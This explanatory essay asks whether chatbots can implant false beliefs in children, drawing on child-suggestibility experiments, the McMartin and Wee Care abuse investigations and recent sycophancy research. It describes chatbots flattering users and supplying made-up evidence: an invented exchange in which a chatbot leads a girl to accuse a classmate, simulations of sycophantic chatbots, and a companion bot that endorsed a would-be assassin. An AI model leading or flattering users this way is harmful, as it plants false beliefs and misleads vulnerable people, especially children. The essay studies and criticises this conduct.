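# Can chatbots implant beliefs in children through leading questions and constant agreement?

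## What it means to implant a belief in a child

Suggestibility is how much questions, statements or social pressure from others change what a person reports, believes or remembers. Psychologists have studied it closely in children since the 1980s, when interviewers in a series of day-care abuse investigations questioned very young witnesses in ways that made their answers unreliable. That research concerned human interviewers, but children now also talk to chatbots, which produce fluent replies from patterns learned in large amounts of text. A chatbot can repeat two of the faults in those interviews by asking questions that contain their own answers and agreeing too readily with what the child says.

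In an invented example, a seven-year-old leaves her red hat on the bus and tells a chatbot that she has lost it. She has already mentioned that she sits next to a boy called Leo. The chatbot replies, "Leo grabbed it off you at break, didn't he?" She types "yes". The chatbot tells her that she is right, that this must have hurt, and that it was mean of Leo to pull the hat off her head in front of everyone.

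### Compliance, false belief and false memory

The transcript does not show what has happened to the girl. She may have complied, saying what the questioner seemed to want while knowing that Leo never touched the hat. She may have formed a false belief that Leo took it, without picturing him doing so, much as an adult accepts a family story about a trip they took at age two. Or she may have a false memory, in which she seems to recall the tug and Leo's face.

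Compliance, belief and memory all produce the same "yes", so a researcher who only counts yeses cannot tell them apart. To detect compliance, another adult with no stake in the answer can ask the girl again later, in private. To test for belief, the adult can tell her that the chatbot makes mistakes and ask whether the hat could be somewhere else. To test for memory, the adult has to ask whether she saw Leo take the hat or heard about it from someone. Answering requires her to judge where her information came from, which psychologists call source monitoring.

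In *Lie for Me*, Hritz and Ceci (2021) used versions of all three tests in one pilot study. Fifty-four children aged 6 to 11 watched a chemist perform tricks at a summer camp. He did not break anything, but a few days later an interviewer asked each child to say that he had broken a test tube, so that she could make sure he did not do it again. Thirty-four children said it. About a week later, a different interviewer told the children that the first one had made mistakes, and asked them to report only what they had seen. Thirteen children then said that he had broken the test tube, including 11 of the original 34. Five said that they had seen it happen, and none of them was older than eight.

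So most of the first answers were probably compliance. The 13 are harder to classify. Hritz and Ceci note that loyalty to the first interviewer, or fear of her, could have kept some children lying, and that a warning as plain as theirs may also have talked some real believers out of their belief. Their larger experiment had 171 children aged 4 to 12 play a game with a research assistant. Afterward, 145 of them claimed to have seen the assistant do at least one piece of damage that the assistant never did. Because the children were not retested, that count shows only what they would say and sign on the spot, not whether they believed it.

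The gap between going along with a suggestion and remembering it is just as wide in older children. Gudjonsson, Giostra and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility*, read a short story to 454 Italian schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 and then asked them 15 misleading questions about it. The children gave in to an average of 7.5 questions, but when they retold the story a week later, their accounts contained an average of only 0.7 planted details. The drop is partly because they volunteered few details of any kind, recalling only about 11 of the story's 40 true ones. A child may also believe a planted detail without mentioning it. Even so, using the first number to measure false memory would greatly overestimate it.

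Adults also confuse belief with memory, which affects how researchers interpret their answers. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews (2016) distinguish three judgements: that an event happened, that one has some experience of recollecting it, and that this recollection is accurate. They count a memory as full only when a person makes both of the last two judgements. In one experiment they describe, two-thirds of participants appeared to remember footage of the assassination of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn, although no such footage existed. On closer questioning, 80% of these "memories" turned out to be beliefs. Across studies that tried to implant a whole childhood event in adults, Brewin and Andrews found that 47% of participants had some recollective experience of it, but only 15% were likely to have had a full memory.

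People often believe an event happened before they remember it. *The Development and Correction of Children's False Memories* (Otgaar, Howe and Bücken) describes a widely held sequence in which a person finds an event plausible, then believes that it happened, and only then can come to remember it. The last step depends on detail. People tend to treat a mental image as a real experience when it is rich in sights, sounds and places, and an image built from someone else's description can be as rich as one from experience. The chatbot's elaboration therefore matters more than its "you're right", because the words "off your head in front of everyone" give the girl a scene to picture.

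### What questions add and what agreement adds

Forensic interviewers sort questions by how much content they supply. The categories below follow Otgaar and colleagues, with examples from the lost hat.

| Type of question | What it supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open prompt (invitation) | No content; the child tells it in her own words | "Tell me what happened." |
| Directive | A request for more about something the child has mentioned | "Where did you last have the hat on?" |
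| Option-posing | Possible answers that the child has not mentioned | "Did somebody take it, or did you leave it somewhere?" |
| Suggestive (leading) | An implied answer, or an unestablished fact taken for granted | "Leo grabbed it off you at break, didn't he?" |

A question's type depends on what has already been said as well as on its wording. "What did Leo do with the hat?" is directive if the girl has said, unprompted, that Leo took it, and suggestive if she has not.

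Agreement is distinct from leading questions. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or give way to its user at the expense of accuracy. Training on users' approval encourages it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, also count protecting the user from embarrassment when criticism would be more useful. Interview researchers use the term "confirmatory feedback" for a single instance of "you're right", whether or not the answer is true.

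The question about Leo introduced the first accusation into the conversation. Agreement, by contrast, strengthens what the child has already said, whether true or false. Children can also make things up without a leading question. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, call this confabulation and score it separately from details that a questioner has planted. If the girl had invented Leo's crime herself, a sycophantic chatbot would still have endorsed it.

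Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show why agreement can harden a belief even in someone who reasons perfectly. Suppose a person has seen some evidence, d₀, and settles on a hypothesis, h\*, which she tells the chatbot. The chatbot replies with a further piece of evidence, d₁, and she updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) · p(h | d₀)

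If d₁ comes from the real world, her beliefs move closer to the truth over repeated rounds. A sycophantic chatbot instead picks d₁ from what she would observe if h\* were true. She doesn't know this, so she applies the same rule and grows steadily surer of h\*, although she has learned nothing about whether it is correct.

In one experiment, 557 adults had three rounds to guess the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, which was "even numbers". Among those working with an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences that fitted it. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with the ordinary chatbot and fell by 57 with the random sequences. The finding on confidence is firmer than the finding on discovering the rule, because sequences chosen to contradict people's guesses did not lead significantly more people to the rule than sequences chosen to confirm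 those guesses.

Agreement should be expected to keep an opinion in place rather than change it, and Naveed and Fain's results are consistent with this. They had 200 adults discuss contested policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of a chatbot. Some versions had instructions to put accuracy first and others to agree. The version made no significant difference to how often people changed their opinions, but participants whose chatbot put accuracy first were more likely to lose confidence than those who used the ordinary version.

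Leading questions and agreement are likely to have more effect together than either has alone. A chatbot that only agrees can reinforce only what the child says, and much of what a seven-year-old says about her day is true. A leading question on its own may get a "yes" that she says only to comply and abandons within the hour. When the chatbot does both, the question supplies the false claim, the child's "yes" makes it something she has said herself, and the chatbot's confirmation then sounds like independent support. In Batista and Griffiths's terms, the leading question sets h\* for her. The chatbot can then ask a question that assumes the theft happened, such as "What did you say to Leo afterwards?"

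In one simulation, chatbots misled the most users when they combined false content with agreement. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled a perfectly rational user who talks to a chatbot for 100 rounds about a claim that is either true or false, and who assumes the chatbot is impartial. They counted how often the user became 99% certain of the falsehood. This happened in half of the conversations with a chatbot that always flattered and was free to invent evidence. A chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, misled fewer users at every rate of invention. One that flattered by choosing among true facts also misled fewer, though still more than an impartial chatbot did. A seven-year-old might plausibly assume that a chatbot is impartial, but nothing in the model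 is specific to children, and its chatbot responds to opinions rather than asking leading questions.

Constant agreement can also weaken the effect of leading questions. If the girl had typed "no, I left it on the bus", a sycophantic chatbot would probably have dropped the suggestion about Leo at once, while a determined human interviewer might have asked again. The danger is therefore mainly to children who say yes the first time.

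### Beliefs about one's past, other people and the world

The chatbot's reply could leave the girl with different kinds of false belief. "Leo pulled my hat off" is a belief about her own past. "Leo is mean" is a belief about another person, and she might still believe it after forgetting about the hat. "The bus company throws lost hats away" is a belief about the world. Most interview research concerns children's beliefs about their own past, because it grew out of court cases that depended on what a child had witnessed.

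Its findings about children's memories do not automatically apply to their beliefs about the world. A child asked about her own morning has at least a faint memory to compare with the suggestion, but she may know nothing about bus companies. It is then sensible for her to believe what she hears, since children learn most of what they know about the world that way. False claims about the world might therefore be easier to implant than false memories, but also easier to correct, because a parent can look them up.

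One kind of belief can also turn into another, as when a child hears a false claim about an event and later reports having seen it. Otgaar and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged three to five watched a magician fail to pull a rabbit out of his hat. Some of them then overheard two adults say that the rabbit had got loose in the school. Two weeks later, these children, and classmates who could have heard the rumour only from them, were as likely to say that they had seen the loose rabbit as children who really had seen one.

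A chatbot is least able to judge what a child says about her own life, because it usually has only her word to go on. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, found that language models accept claims more readily on questions they cannot answer correctly, to the point of giving high confidence to several mutually exclusive answers. They tested models on trivia and biographies, and a model has even less information about a child's morning at school.

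The philosopher Lucy Osler builds a general argument on this dependence in *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which the journal *Philosophy & Technology* published in 2026. She argues that people can hallucinate with a chatbot. The more usual idea is that a chatbot hallucinates at its user, producing falsehoods the user may believe. Osler starts from the theory of distributed cognition, which holds that remembering and reasoning are often spread across a person and the tools or companions that person relies on. The standard example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who uses a notebook as his memory. If Otto relied on a chatbot instead, and it listed an invented museum among his favourite places, the mistake would be part of his remembering and not just an error in a text he had read.

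In Osler's other kind of case, the error begins with the user. Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021, had told his chatbot companion that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. The chatbot sustained his false belief and built on it. Osler thinks such systems are unusually persuasive because they serve as both a record and a companion, and companionship gives people the sense that others share their reality. Her two kinds of case correspond closely to new content and agreement.

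Osler's argument is philosophical, and she presents no measurements. Her main case is an adult whom doctors judged to be psychotic, and she calls it speculative that the chatbot's approval helped turn his belief into action. But her point about company does not depend on the theory of distributed cognition, and it applies to the girl with the hat, who has heard a friendly voice confirm her account.

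### The line between implanting and teaching

Anyone who teaches a child changes what the child believes, mostly by telling her things. *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly* quotes the psychologist William McDougall, who in 1919 defined suggestion as communication that wins acceptance "in the absence of logically adequate grounds". By that definition, implanting a belief differs from teaching it in how the child comes to accept it, whether or not the belief is true. If Leo really had taken the hat, the chatbot would still have implanted the belief, because it had no grounds for the claim and gave the girl none.

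McDougall's standard is hard to apply to a seven-year-old, who rarely has logically adequate grounds for what she believes. Three more practical questions can largely replace it: whether the speaker gives reasons, whether the child or someone near her can check the claim, and whether she can disagree without penalty. A teacher who says that whales are mammals can explain that they breathe air and feed their young on milk. The class can check this in a book, and a pupil who insists that whales are fish gets an explanation. The chatbot gave no reason for accusing Leo. It asked about something that only the two children could confirm, and it phrased the question so that answering "no" meant contradicting it.

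Plenty of ordinary teaching fails one of these tests. A child who learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia usually hears no reasons, but it would be odd to say that her teacher had implanted the belief, because anyone could catch a mistake by checking an atlas. There is seldom a comparable record for claims about a child's own past, so the other two tests matter more for those claims.

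## Criminal investigations in which children were questioned suggestively

In many allegations of child sexual abuse, the child is the only witness and there is no medical evidence, so investigators rely mostly on the child's answers. In the American day-care investigations of the 1980s and early 1990s, investigators questioned whole groups of preschool children, some of whom came to describe bizarre abuse, parts of which could not have happened. Psychologists have since studied the interview transcripts from two of these investigations, at the McMartin preschool and the Wee Care nursery.

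### The McMartin and Wee Care cases

The McMartin case began in Manhattan Beach, California, in 1983, when a mother told the police that a teacher, Ray Buckey, had molested her son. The police sent about 200 families a letter that named Buckey, listed sexual acts he might have committed and asked parents to question their children. A therapy clinic then interviewed several hundred pupils, and by the spring of 1984 the number of supposed victims had reached 360. Children described flying witches, a trip in a hot-air balloon and tunnels under the school, but excavators found no tunnels. One child, looking through a set of photographs, picked out a well-known film actor as an abuser.

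Prosecutors charged seven people, but a new district attorney dropped the charges against five of them in 1986, calling the evidence "incredibly weak". In 1990 a jury acquitted Buckey's mother on every count and Buckey on 52 of 65. Prosecutors gave up after a second jury could not agree on the counts they retried. Buckey had spent five years in jail. *How Sexual Abuse Interviews Go Astray* (Wood and Garven, 2000) reports that jurors said afterwards that suggestive interviewing had undermined the children's credibility. Yet most of the jurors who spoke to the press also believed that someone had molested the children. If they were right, the suggestive interviewing helped prevent prosecutors from proving a real crime.

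Nobody complained about Margaret Kelly Michaels during the seven months she worked at Wee Care, a nursery school in Maplewood, New Jersey. In late April 1985, as she was leaving, a nurse took a four-year-old pupil's temperature rectally, and the boy remarked that his teacher did the same to him. According to the Superior Court of NewJersey, Appellate Division, in *State v. Michaels* (1993), investigators spoke to a few children at first and then to almost everyone Michaels could have had contact with. The children came to say that she had assaulted them with cutlery, made them eat excrement and undressed in the lunch room in front of other adults. Her colleagues had seen nothing improper. Only five of the nineteen children who testified had been in her class. A jury convicted her on 115 counts in 1988, and the judge sentenced her to 47 years in prison.

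Wood and Garven quote a district attorney who remembered the Michaels case as the first sexual abuse case that an appeals court overturned because of bad interviewing. Another main ground for the 1993 ruling was the testimony of the prosecution's expert, who had presented 32 behaviours as possible signs of abuse. The judges held that her testimony went beyond what the law allowed and was enough to require reversal. They also found the questioning highly improper, and said that the state could not retry Michaels without a hearing on whether the children's evidence was still reliable. The Supreme Court of New Jersey, in *State of New Jersey v. Margaret Kelly Michaels* (1994), agreed, and required prosecutors to prove reliability by "clear and convincing evidence". Prosecutors dropped the case that December. Neither court decided whether any abuse had taken place, and the Supreme Court left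 open whether children are more suggestible than adults.

### How investigators questioned the Wee Care children

The Supreme Court had 39 transcripts of interviews with 34 children. The table lists techniques from them under the four categories Wood and Garven recommend: suggestiveness (the interviewer brings in new information), influence (social pressure), reinforcement (reward and punishment) and removal from direct experience (guessing or pretending instead of reporting).

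| Technique | Category | Example from Wee Care |
|---|---|---|
| Introducing new information | Suggestiveness | Investigators asked 29 of the 34 children questions implying that sexual acts had occurred |
| Telling a child what others have said | Influence | They told 17 children that others had already reported bad things Kelly did |
| Running down the suspect | Influence | They told 15 children that Kelly was in jail for doing bad things |
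| Praising or rewarding accusations | Reinforcement | They gave mock police badges to children who cooperated |
| Expressing disbelief at denials | Reinforcement | When a boy said that none of his friends had got hurt, an investigator replied that the friends had said otherwise |
| Repeating a question | Reinforcement | After a girl said that Kelly had never hurt her, a detective asked again about a knife, a spoon and a fork |
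| Inviting speculation | Removal from direct experience | An investigator asked a boy how he thought Kelly might hurt someone with a wooden spoon |

The excerpts in the court's appendix show how these techniques worked on particular children. An investigator told a three-year-old girl that she had earlier said Kelly did a lot of bad things. This came after a break in the recording, so nobody can check whether she had said it. She replied that Kelly was in jail for doing bad things, but she could not name any and was certain that Kelly had never hurt her. Twelve days later she told a detective that Kelly had done bad things to her, most recently "yesterday", although Michaels had left the school more than two months earlier. When he asked what had made Kelly a bad girl, she answered that Kelly had read. She had learned an opinion of her teacher, or at least learned to repeat one, but could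 not connect it to anything Kelly had done wrong.

The investigators also suggested the event itself to a boy of four and a half. One of them asked whether Kelly had hurt him with a fork, and he said that he did not know and had forgotten. They told him several times that he could leave once he answered. Then one asked what she had used, and he said the fork. An investigator had introduced the fork earlier in the transcript, but to someone who reads only the last exchange, the boy seems to volunteer it in reply to a fairly neutral question.

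A six-year-old held out much longer. He complained that the investigator was "teaching" him. When asked how Michaels might hurt someone with a wooden spoon, he used a doll to show a smack, but he later said he had never seen anybody get hurt. The investigator treated the boy's guess as evidence, telling him he must have seen it because he could not otherwise have shown it on the doll. The investigator also offered him a tour of the jail and said he would have to tell the boy's friends that the boy hadn't wanted to help. The boy still made no further accusations against Michaels.

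*Suggestive interviewing in the McMartin Preschool and Kelly Michaels daycare abuse cases* (Schreiber, Bellah and colleagues, 2006) analysed 54 interview transcripts, some from the two day-care cases and some from ordinary child-protection work. The day-care interviewers were significantly more likely than the child-protection interviewers to introduce suggestive information, give praise and promises, express disapproval or disbelief, press children to conform, and invite them to pretend or speculate. Not every difference held for both cases.

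Schreiber and colleagues measured what interviewers did, so their comparison does not show which techniques produced false answers, or whether all of them did. *More than suggestion* (1998), an experiment modelled on the McMartin interviews, had already found that the combination of techniques produced far more false accusations than suggestive questions alone. The evidence on some individual techniques was weaker. Wood and Garven wrote in 2000 that no study had conclusively shown that inviting speculation leads children to make false allegations. They advised against it based on clinical observation, the courts' distrust of speculative testimony and laboratory work on imagined events.

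### What the case records leave open

The day-care records describe conditions that no experimenter could ethically reproduce. The accusations were grave and the parents were frightened. Some Wee Care children had repeated interviews over nearly two years, whereas a child in a typical experiment answers questions about a harmless event a few times at most. These cases are among the best evidence available on the effects of prolonged suggestive questioning when something real is at stake.

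The main weakness of these investigations as evidence is that nobody knows what happened to most of the children. A researcher can safely call the balloon trip false, but a more plausible accusation from the same child could still be true. Nobody questioned a similar group of children neutrally about the same teacher for comparison. The pupils also talked to one another and to their parents, so researchers cannot isolate the interviewers' influence. Half of the earliest Wee Care interviews were not recorded, so a detail that seems to come from a child on tape may have come from an adult a week earlier.

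The records also make it hard to tell whether children were complying with interviewers or had formed false memories. The New Jersey Supreme Court cited an Idaho ruling that once a child's memory is tainted, it is as real to the child as any other. But in 2005 a former McMartin pupil, by then an adult, admitted having lied, and recalled that the interviewers repeated a question whenever they disliked the answer and that being dishonest had felt uncomfortable. If accurate, this account describes compliance, but it is one person's recollection after some twenty years, and other pupils may have come to believe what they said.

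These cases became famous because they were extreme. Laney and Loftus call the vivid accusations of the period a biased sample, because many more accusations involved ordinary settings and attracted no press attention.

### Suggestive questioning in overturned convictions

*Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* (Denne, Sullivan and Neal, 2026) examined all 339 exonerations for child sexual abuse in the US National Registry of Exonerations as of December 2025. The researchers found suggestive questioning in 74 of them (21.8%). The real number is probably higher, because they worked from summaries about a page long and counted suggestive questioning only where a summary explicitly mentioned it.

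Suggestive questioning became much less common over time, appearing in 42.7% of the cases with convictions from 1981 to 1990, 17.1% of those from 1991 to 2000, and 10.6% of those from 2011 to 2020. Better interviewing is a likely reason, but the sample may exaggerate the decline. Of the 89 cases from the 1980s, 29 involved the panic about satanic and day-care abuse, in which suggestive questioning was common and a single investigation could produce several wrongful convictions. Recent wrongful convictions may also not have been discovered yet, since the average conviction in the sample dates from 1997 and the average exoneration from 2008.

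Case summaries mentioned suggestive questioning in 6 of 20 cases with a child under four, 28 of 112 with a child aged four to seven, and 26 of 135 with a child aged eight to eleven. It was less common among adolescents. Denne and colleagues describe ages four to seven as the peak. The share was slightly higher among children under four, but that group is too small for the difference to mean much. The figure for eight- to eleven-year-olds is more relevant to chatbots because children of that age can read and type for themselves. However, it shows only how often summaries mentioned suggestive questioning in cases that later failed, not how suggestible these children are.

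The 21.8% does not measure the proportion of wrongful convictions that suggestive questioning caused. The registry lists perjury or false accusation as a reason in 85% of the cases, and most cases had more than one reason. Denne and colleagues had no comparable set of sound convictions, so they could not say whether suggestive questioning is more common in wrongful ones. Exoneration also does not prove innocence, since a court may overturn a conviction because of official misconduct or a poor defence.

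A false accusation can also arise when a child really was abused. In 1984, prosecutors charged Bernard Baran with sexually assaulting several children at the early childhood centre where he worked, after one of them tested positive for a sexually transmitted infection. He was later exonerated after evidence emerged that interviewers had used highly suggestive and coercive questions. The infection still suggests that someone had abused that child, so the questioning may have led to the wrong person being blamed for real abuse. Such an error is harder to notice than an invented balloon trip because part of the story is true.

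### Repeated doubt and children who take back an allegation

Suggestion can also lead a child to withdraw a true report. Szojka, Wylie and colleagues (2026), in *Recanting Children's Descriptions of Influences and Pressures to Recant*, studied interviews with 53 children aged 4 to 15 in Los Angeles County. All had disclosed sexual abuse and then told a trained interviewer that none had happened. In every case where records named the accused, it was a relative. The child-protection agency had still found enough evidence to substantiate the abuse in about nine out of ten cases.

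Of the 53 children, 87% mentioned at least one thing that might have led them to recant. Many spoke of circumstances, such as missing the accused man or living apart from their family. About half (49%) described other people's disapproval or attempts to change their minds. This pressure came mostly from family (mentioned by 38% of the children) and rarely from the accused (4%).

Mothers tended to keep asking a child whether the allegation was true, and seldom told the child outright to take it back. One 12-year-old recalled that her mother begged her to tell the truth, and she answered that she already was. Her mother cried and was sick at night, and eventually the girl apologized and said she had lied. Another girl, aged 13, was asked whether it was true by her mother, her mother's friend and her godmother. When she told her godmother that the abuse had happened, her godmother asked again,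 and the girl finally recanted to her.

None of these questions planted a false detail. "Is it true?" is neutrally worded, and a parent who has just heard such a thing has good reason to ask it, but repeating the question changes its effect. The New Jersey Supreme Court said of Wee Care that a child who is asked a question again straight after answering it will normally assume that the first answer was wrong or unwelcome. Investigators at Wee Care repeated questions after denials, and relatives in Los Angeles repeated them after accusations, so in both places the child could work out which answer would end the questioning.

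Szojka and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original allegations may have been false and some of the recantations true. They also had no comparison group of children who stood by their accounts, and many of those children may have faced the same doubts at home. The interviews give better evidence of what kind of change took place. More than half of the children spoke of guilt, and one girl said she had recanted because she did not want her mother to suffer. If the abuse was real, statements like hers suggest compliance rather than a change in memory.

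## Experiments on leading, repeated and imaginative questions

Psychologists can avoid the main weakness of the court records by staging an event themselves, so that they know what the children saw. They can then count how many children report something false after suggestive questioning, and how many stick to it when another adult expresses doubt. The best-known experiments of this kind involved a visitor called Sam Stone, a mousetrap accident that never happened, and a science show.

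### The clumsy visitor

Leichtman and Ceci (1995), in *The Effects of Stereotypes and Suggestions on Preschoolers' Reports*, studied 176 children aged three to six at day-care centres. A stranger introduced as Sam Stone came into each classroom at story time, said he knew the story, walked around the room and waved goodbye. The visit lasted about two minutes, and he did no damage.

In the month before Sam Stone's visit, research assistants told some of the children 12 stories in which he was kind but clumsy, breaking a doll or spilling a drink. Other children heard no stories but had four suggestive interviews after the visit. In the first, the interviewer showed them a torn book and a stained teddy bear and asked who had damaged them. From the second interview on, she asked questions as if Sam Stone had done it, such as "Was Sam Stone happy or sad that he got the bear dirty?" A third group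 had both the stories and the interviews, and a control group had neither.

Ten weeks after the visit, a new interviewer asked every child to tell her everything that had happened. She then said she had heard something about a book and a teddy bear. If a child accused Sam Stone, she asked whether the child had seen him do it, and she challenged those who said yes with "You didn't really see him do this, did you?" The table gives the results for the three- and four-year-olds. The first column of figures counts children, and the others mostly count answers, because each child could accuse him of two things.

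| What adults had done | Volunteered a misdeed | Reported one when asked about the book or bear | Claimed to have seen it | Kept to it when challenged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (control) | 0% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Told stories about his clumsiness | 0% | 37% | 18% | 10% |
| Asked suggestive questions | 21% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| Both | 46% | 72% | 44% | 21% |

His reputation alone led no child to volunteer a misdeed, but it made many of the youngest willing to blame him once someone mentioned the book or the bear. Suggestive questions had a larger effect, and the two together had the largest. The five- and six-year-olds did better, though 14% of them volunteered a misdeed after suggestive questions alone and 30% after both. Of the 22 older children who had only the suggestive questions, two still insisted when challenged that they had seen him do it.

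The challenge that reduced accusations from 72% to 21% was itself a leading question in the opposite direction, and a child eager to please would have given in to it whatever she believed. The drop therefore does not establish that most of the accusations were compliance. Leichtman and Ceci acknowledge that their experiment could not separate changed memories from compliance. They also assigned whole classrooms to each treatment, to keep children from revealing the experiment to their classmates. With only eight classrooms, ordinary differences between classes may account for part of the gaps between treatments.

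Some children added details that nobody had suggested, such as Sam Stone soaking the bear in hot water before smearing it with a crayon. Leichtman and Ceci showed videos of three children to 119 researchers and clinicians who worked on children's testimony. The audience found the girl who made the most false claims the most credible, and the girl whose account was entirely accurate the least credible. With only three hand-picked videos, the study cannot establish how often professionals make this mistake, but a parent who hears such a story later is unlikely to judge it more accurately.

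### Thinking about things that never happened

The children who accused Sam Stone had heard an adult say he was guilty. In the mousetrap study, which Stephen Ceci and two colleagues published in 1994, interviewers mainly asked children to think. The interviewers saw preschool children seven to ten times over ten weeks, according to the legal scholar Lyon (1999) in *New Wave in Children's Suggestibility Research*. At each meeting, the interviewer held cards with events written on them, some real and some invented. One invented event was getting a hand caught in a mousetrap and going to hospital. The interviewer told the child that only some of the events had happened and asked the child to "think real hard" about whether each one had.

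After ten weeks, a new interviewer asked whether the events had happened. Fifty-eight per cent of the children told a false story about at least one invented event, and 25% said that most of the invented events had happened. One child described going to hospital in the family van and getting a small bandage on one finger. In the child's account, a brother had pushed the child into the trap, which was in the basement beside the firewood, and it had all happened "yesterday".

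The interviewer named each event before the child said anything about it, so none of these reports was unprompted. The 58% also counts children who told a story whether or not they would have stood by it if challenged, and some preschoolers would have said yes the first time they heard the question. The result is notable because the questioning was so mild. The interviewers did not claim that the accident had happened, and they warned the children that some of the events were false.

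In the first round of this research, children of all ages were about equally likely to mistake an imagined event for a real one. When the researchers changed the procedure to make events easier to picture, younger preschoolers became more likely than older ones to make this mistake, which suggests that picturing the event mattered. Ceci, Loftus and colleagues (1994) concluded that young preschoolers sometimes claim to remember experiencing things they have only thought about or heard from others.

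In a later study described by Lyon, Maggie Bruck and colleagues interviewed 16 preschoolers five times about two real events and two invented ones. In the invented events, the child had helped a woman find her lost monkey or watched a man steal food from the day-care centre. When a child denied an event, the interviewer asked the child to pretend that it had happened and then asked the same questions about it. By the third interview, most children had agreed that all four events had happened, and most still did at the end, when a new interviewer asked an open question. The interviewers also used peer pressure and selective praise, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from pretending.

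### A misleading story at bedtime

Children can also pick up false information before any interview begins. In *Children's eyewitness reports after exposure to misinformation from parents* (Poole and Lindsay, 2001), 114 children aged three to eight took part in demonstrations with a man called Mr. Science, such as floating a paper clip with a magnet. About three months later, their parents read them a story called "A Visit to Mr. Science", which described two demonstrations the child had seen, two the child had not, and an incident of unpleasant touching that never took place. In one version, a wet wipe got around the child's mouth and tasted horrible.

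Interviewers questioned the children soon after the story and again about a month later. They began with open prompts, then asked direct yes/no questions, and finally explained that the story might have included things that hadn't happened and asked where each memory came from. Many children described invented events even in response to the open prompts, which add no false information but can't remove what a child has already absorbed. Older children were as likely to describe invented events at this stage as younger ones.

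Accuracy fell markedly when the interviewers turned to direct questions, especially among the younger children. The older children withdrew many of their false reports once the interviewers asked about sources, but the younger children did not. The instructions about sources were the part of the experiment most like the challenge in the Sam Stone study, though they were gentler and told the child what kind of mistake to look for.

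In Poole and Lindsay (2001), *Supplementary Report*, between 35% and 39% of children in each age group failed to correctly deny the touching when asked about it directly soon after the story. A month later, the figure had risen to 55% among three- and four-year-olds but fallen to 22% among five- and six-year-olds and 13% among seven- and eight-year-olds.

The interviewers also asked for a description after every direct question, even when the child had said no. Many children who had correctly denied an event then described it, using what they had heard in the story. Soon after the story, 55% of the youngest group and 45% of the oldest gave some description of the touching. "Tell me about it" is normally among the safest things to say to a child, but here it implied that the event had happened.

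The children's accounts would have given a listener little sign that they had only heard about some of the demonstrations. Their descriptions of these averaged 11.3 pieces of information, against 11.5 for demonstrations they had seen. Only 23 children mentioned the story while talking about the science visit, and only seven said outright that something in it had not happened.

### How a suggestion comes to feel like a memory

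A child who barely remembers an event has little to check a false account against. Otgaar and colleagues explain this through fuzzy-trace theory, in which people store two records of an experience. One contains specific details, such as the colour of a robber's jacket, and the other contains the general meaning, such as that a robbery took place. The details fade sooner, and the person then relies on the general record and can more easily accept someone else's details. Preschoolers may also store weaker records to begin with, although Leichtman and Ceci note that some psychologists doubt whether the strength of a memory determines suggestibility.

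Most researchers use source monitoring, the process of judging where a memory came from, to explain why a child later thinks she saw something that was only suggested to her. A weak memory explains only why she fails to reject the suggestion. A question about how Sam Stone dirtied the bear leads the child to picture him doing it, and each further question brings the picture back and adds to it. When somebody asks her weeks later what happened, she recalls the picture but has to infer its source from its qualities. Vivid detail suggests a real experience, as with the scene of Leo and the hat, while traces of mental effort, such as having reasoned about what Sam might have done, suggest imagination. If picturing Sam took little effort and produced plenty of detail, she is likely to get the source wrong.

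Leichtman and Ceci propose that social pressure followed by source confusion can produce a false memory. In their account, a child may first accept an adult's claim because the adult seems to know better or because disagreeing is uncomfortable. She then talks and thinks about it in later interviews, which strengthens her mental image of the event until she can no longer tell it from something she saw. Their data are consistent with this sequence but do not establish it, because the researchers did not track what each child believed from week to week.

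Even careful questions can make an event seem familiar. Poole and Lindsay asked about some demonstrations that the children had neither seen nor heard about in the story. In the last interview, children as old as eight often said that these had been in the story. Poole and Lindsay suggest that the previous month's questions had made the demonstrations familiar, and that the children wrongly thought they were familiar from the story.

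Children are less likely to falsely remember a suggested event if it seems implausible. Otgaar and colleagues describe a 1999 experiment in which Kathy Pezdek and Danelle Hodge told 39 children, aged 5 to 7 or 9 to 12, that at age four they had got lost in a shopping mall and had received an enema. Fourteen children falsely remembered getting lost but not the enema, and only one remembered the enema but not getting lost. Children know what getting lost in a shop is like and can easily imagine it. Most of what a chatbot might wrongly guess about a child's day, such as a quarrel or a stolen hat, is at least as easy to imagine.

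### Three kinds of repetition

Repeating an open question does little harm to children's accuracy. The control children in the Sam Stone study had four neutral interviews in the weeks after his visit, and none volunteered in the fifth that he had done anything wrong. Poole and Lindsay gave each child five open prompts in a row, and children of every age gave new, accurate information in response to later prompts. Error rates generally stayed low from one prompt to the next, even three or four months after the science show.

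A repeated yes/no question is riskier because the child has already given a complete answer. As the New Jersey Supreme Court noted in the Wee Care case, she may conclude that her answer was wrong or unwelcome. She can conclude this without any change in her memory, and the inference is sensible because adults often repeat a question after a child makes a mistake, for instance at school.

*Amicus Brief for the Case of State of New Jersey v. Michaels* (1994), which the Committee of Concerned Social Scientists submitted to the court in the Wee Care case, describes an experiment by William Cassel and David Bjorklund. They questioned children and adults about a video the participants had watched a week earlier. Anyone who resisted a leading question got a more suggestive version of it. Kindergarten children were more likely than older participants to change their answers to the one the interviewer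 wanted. Because the second question was more suggestive than the first, the experiment does not isolate the effect of asking twice.

Repeated questioning can also confuse a witness who had something true to report. Leichtman and Ceci quote a girl whose testimony helped convict a man of murder in Texas. She had seen red stains on his shirt and at first did not know whether they were blood or chili, since he worked in a salsa factory. In a sworn statement 12 days before his scheduled execution, she said that "the more questions I was asked, the more confused I became". She had also claimed to be certain because she thought the adults wanted certainty. The man eventually went free.

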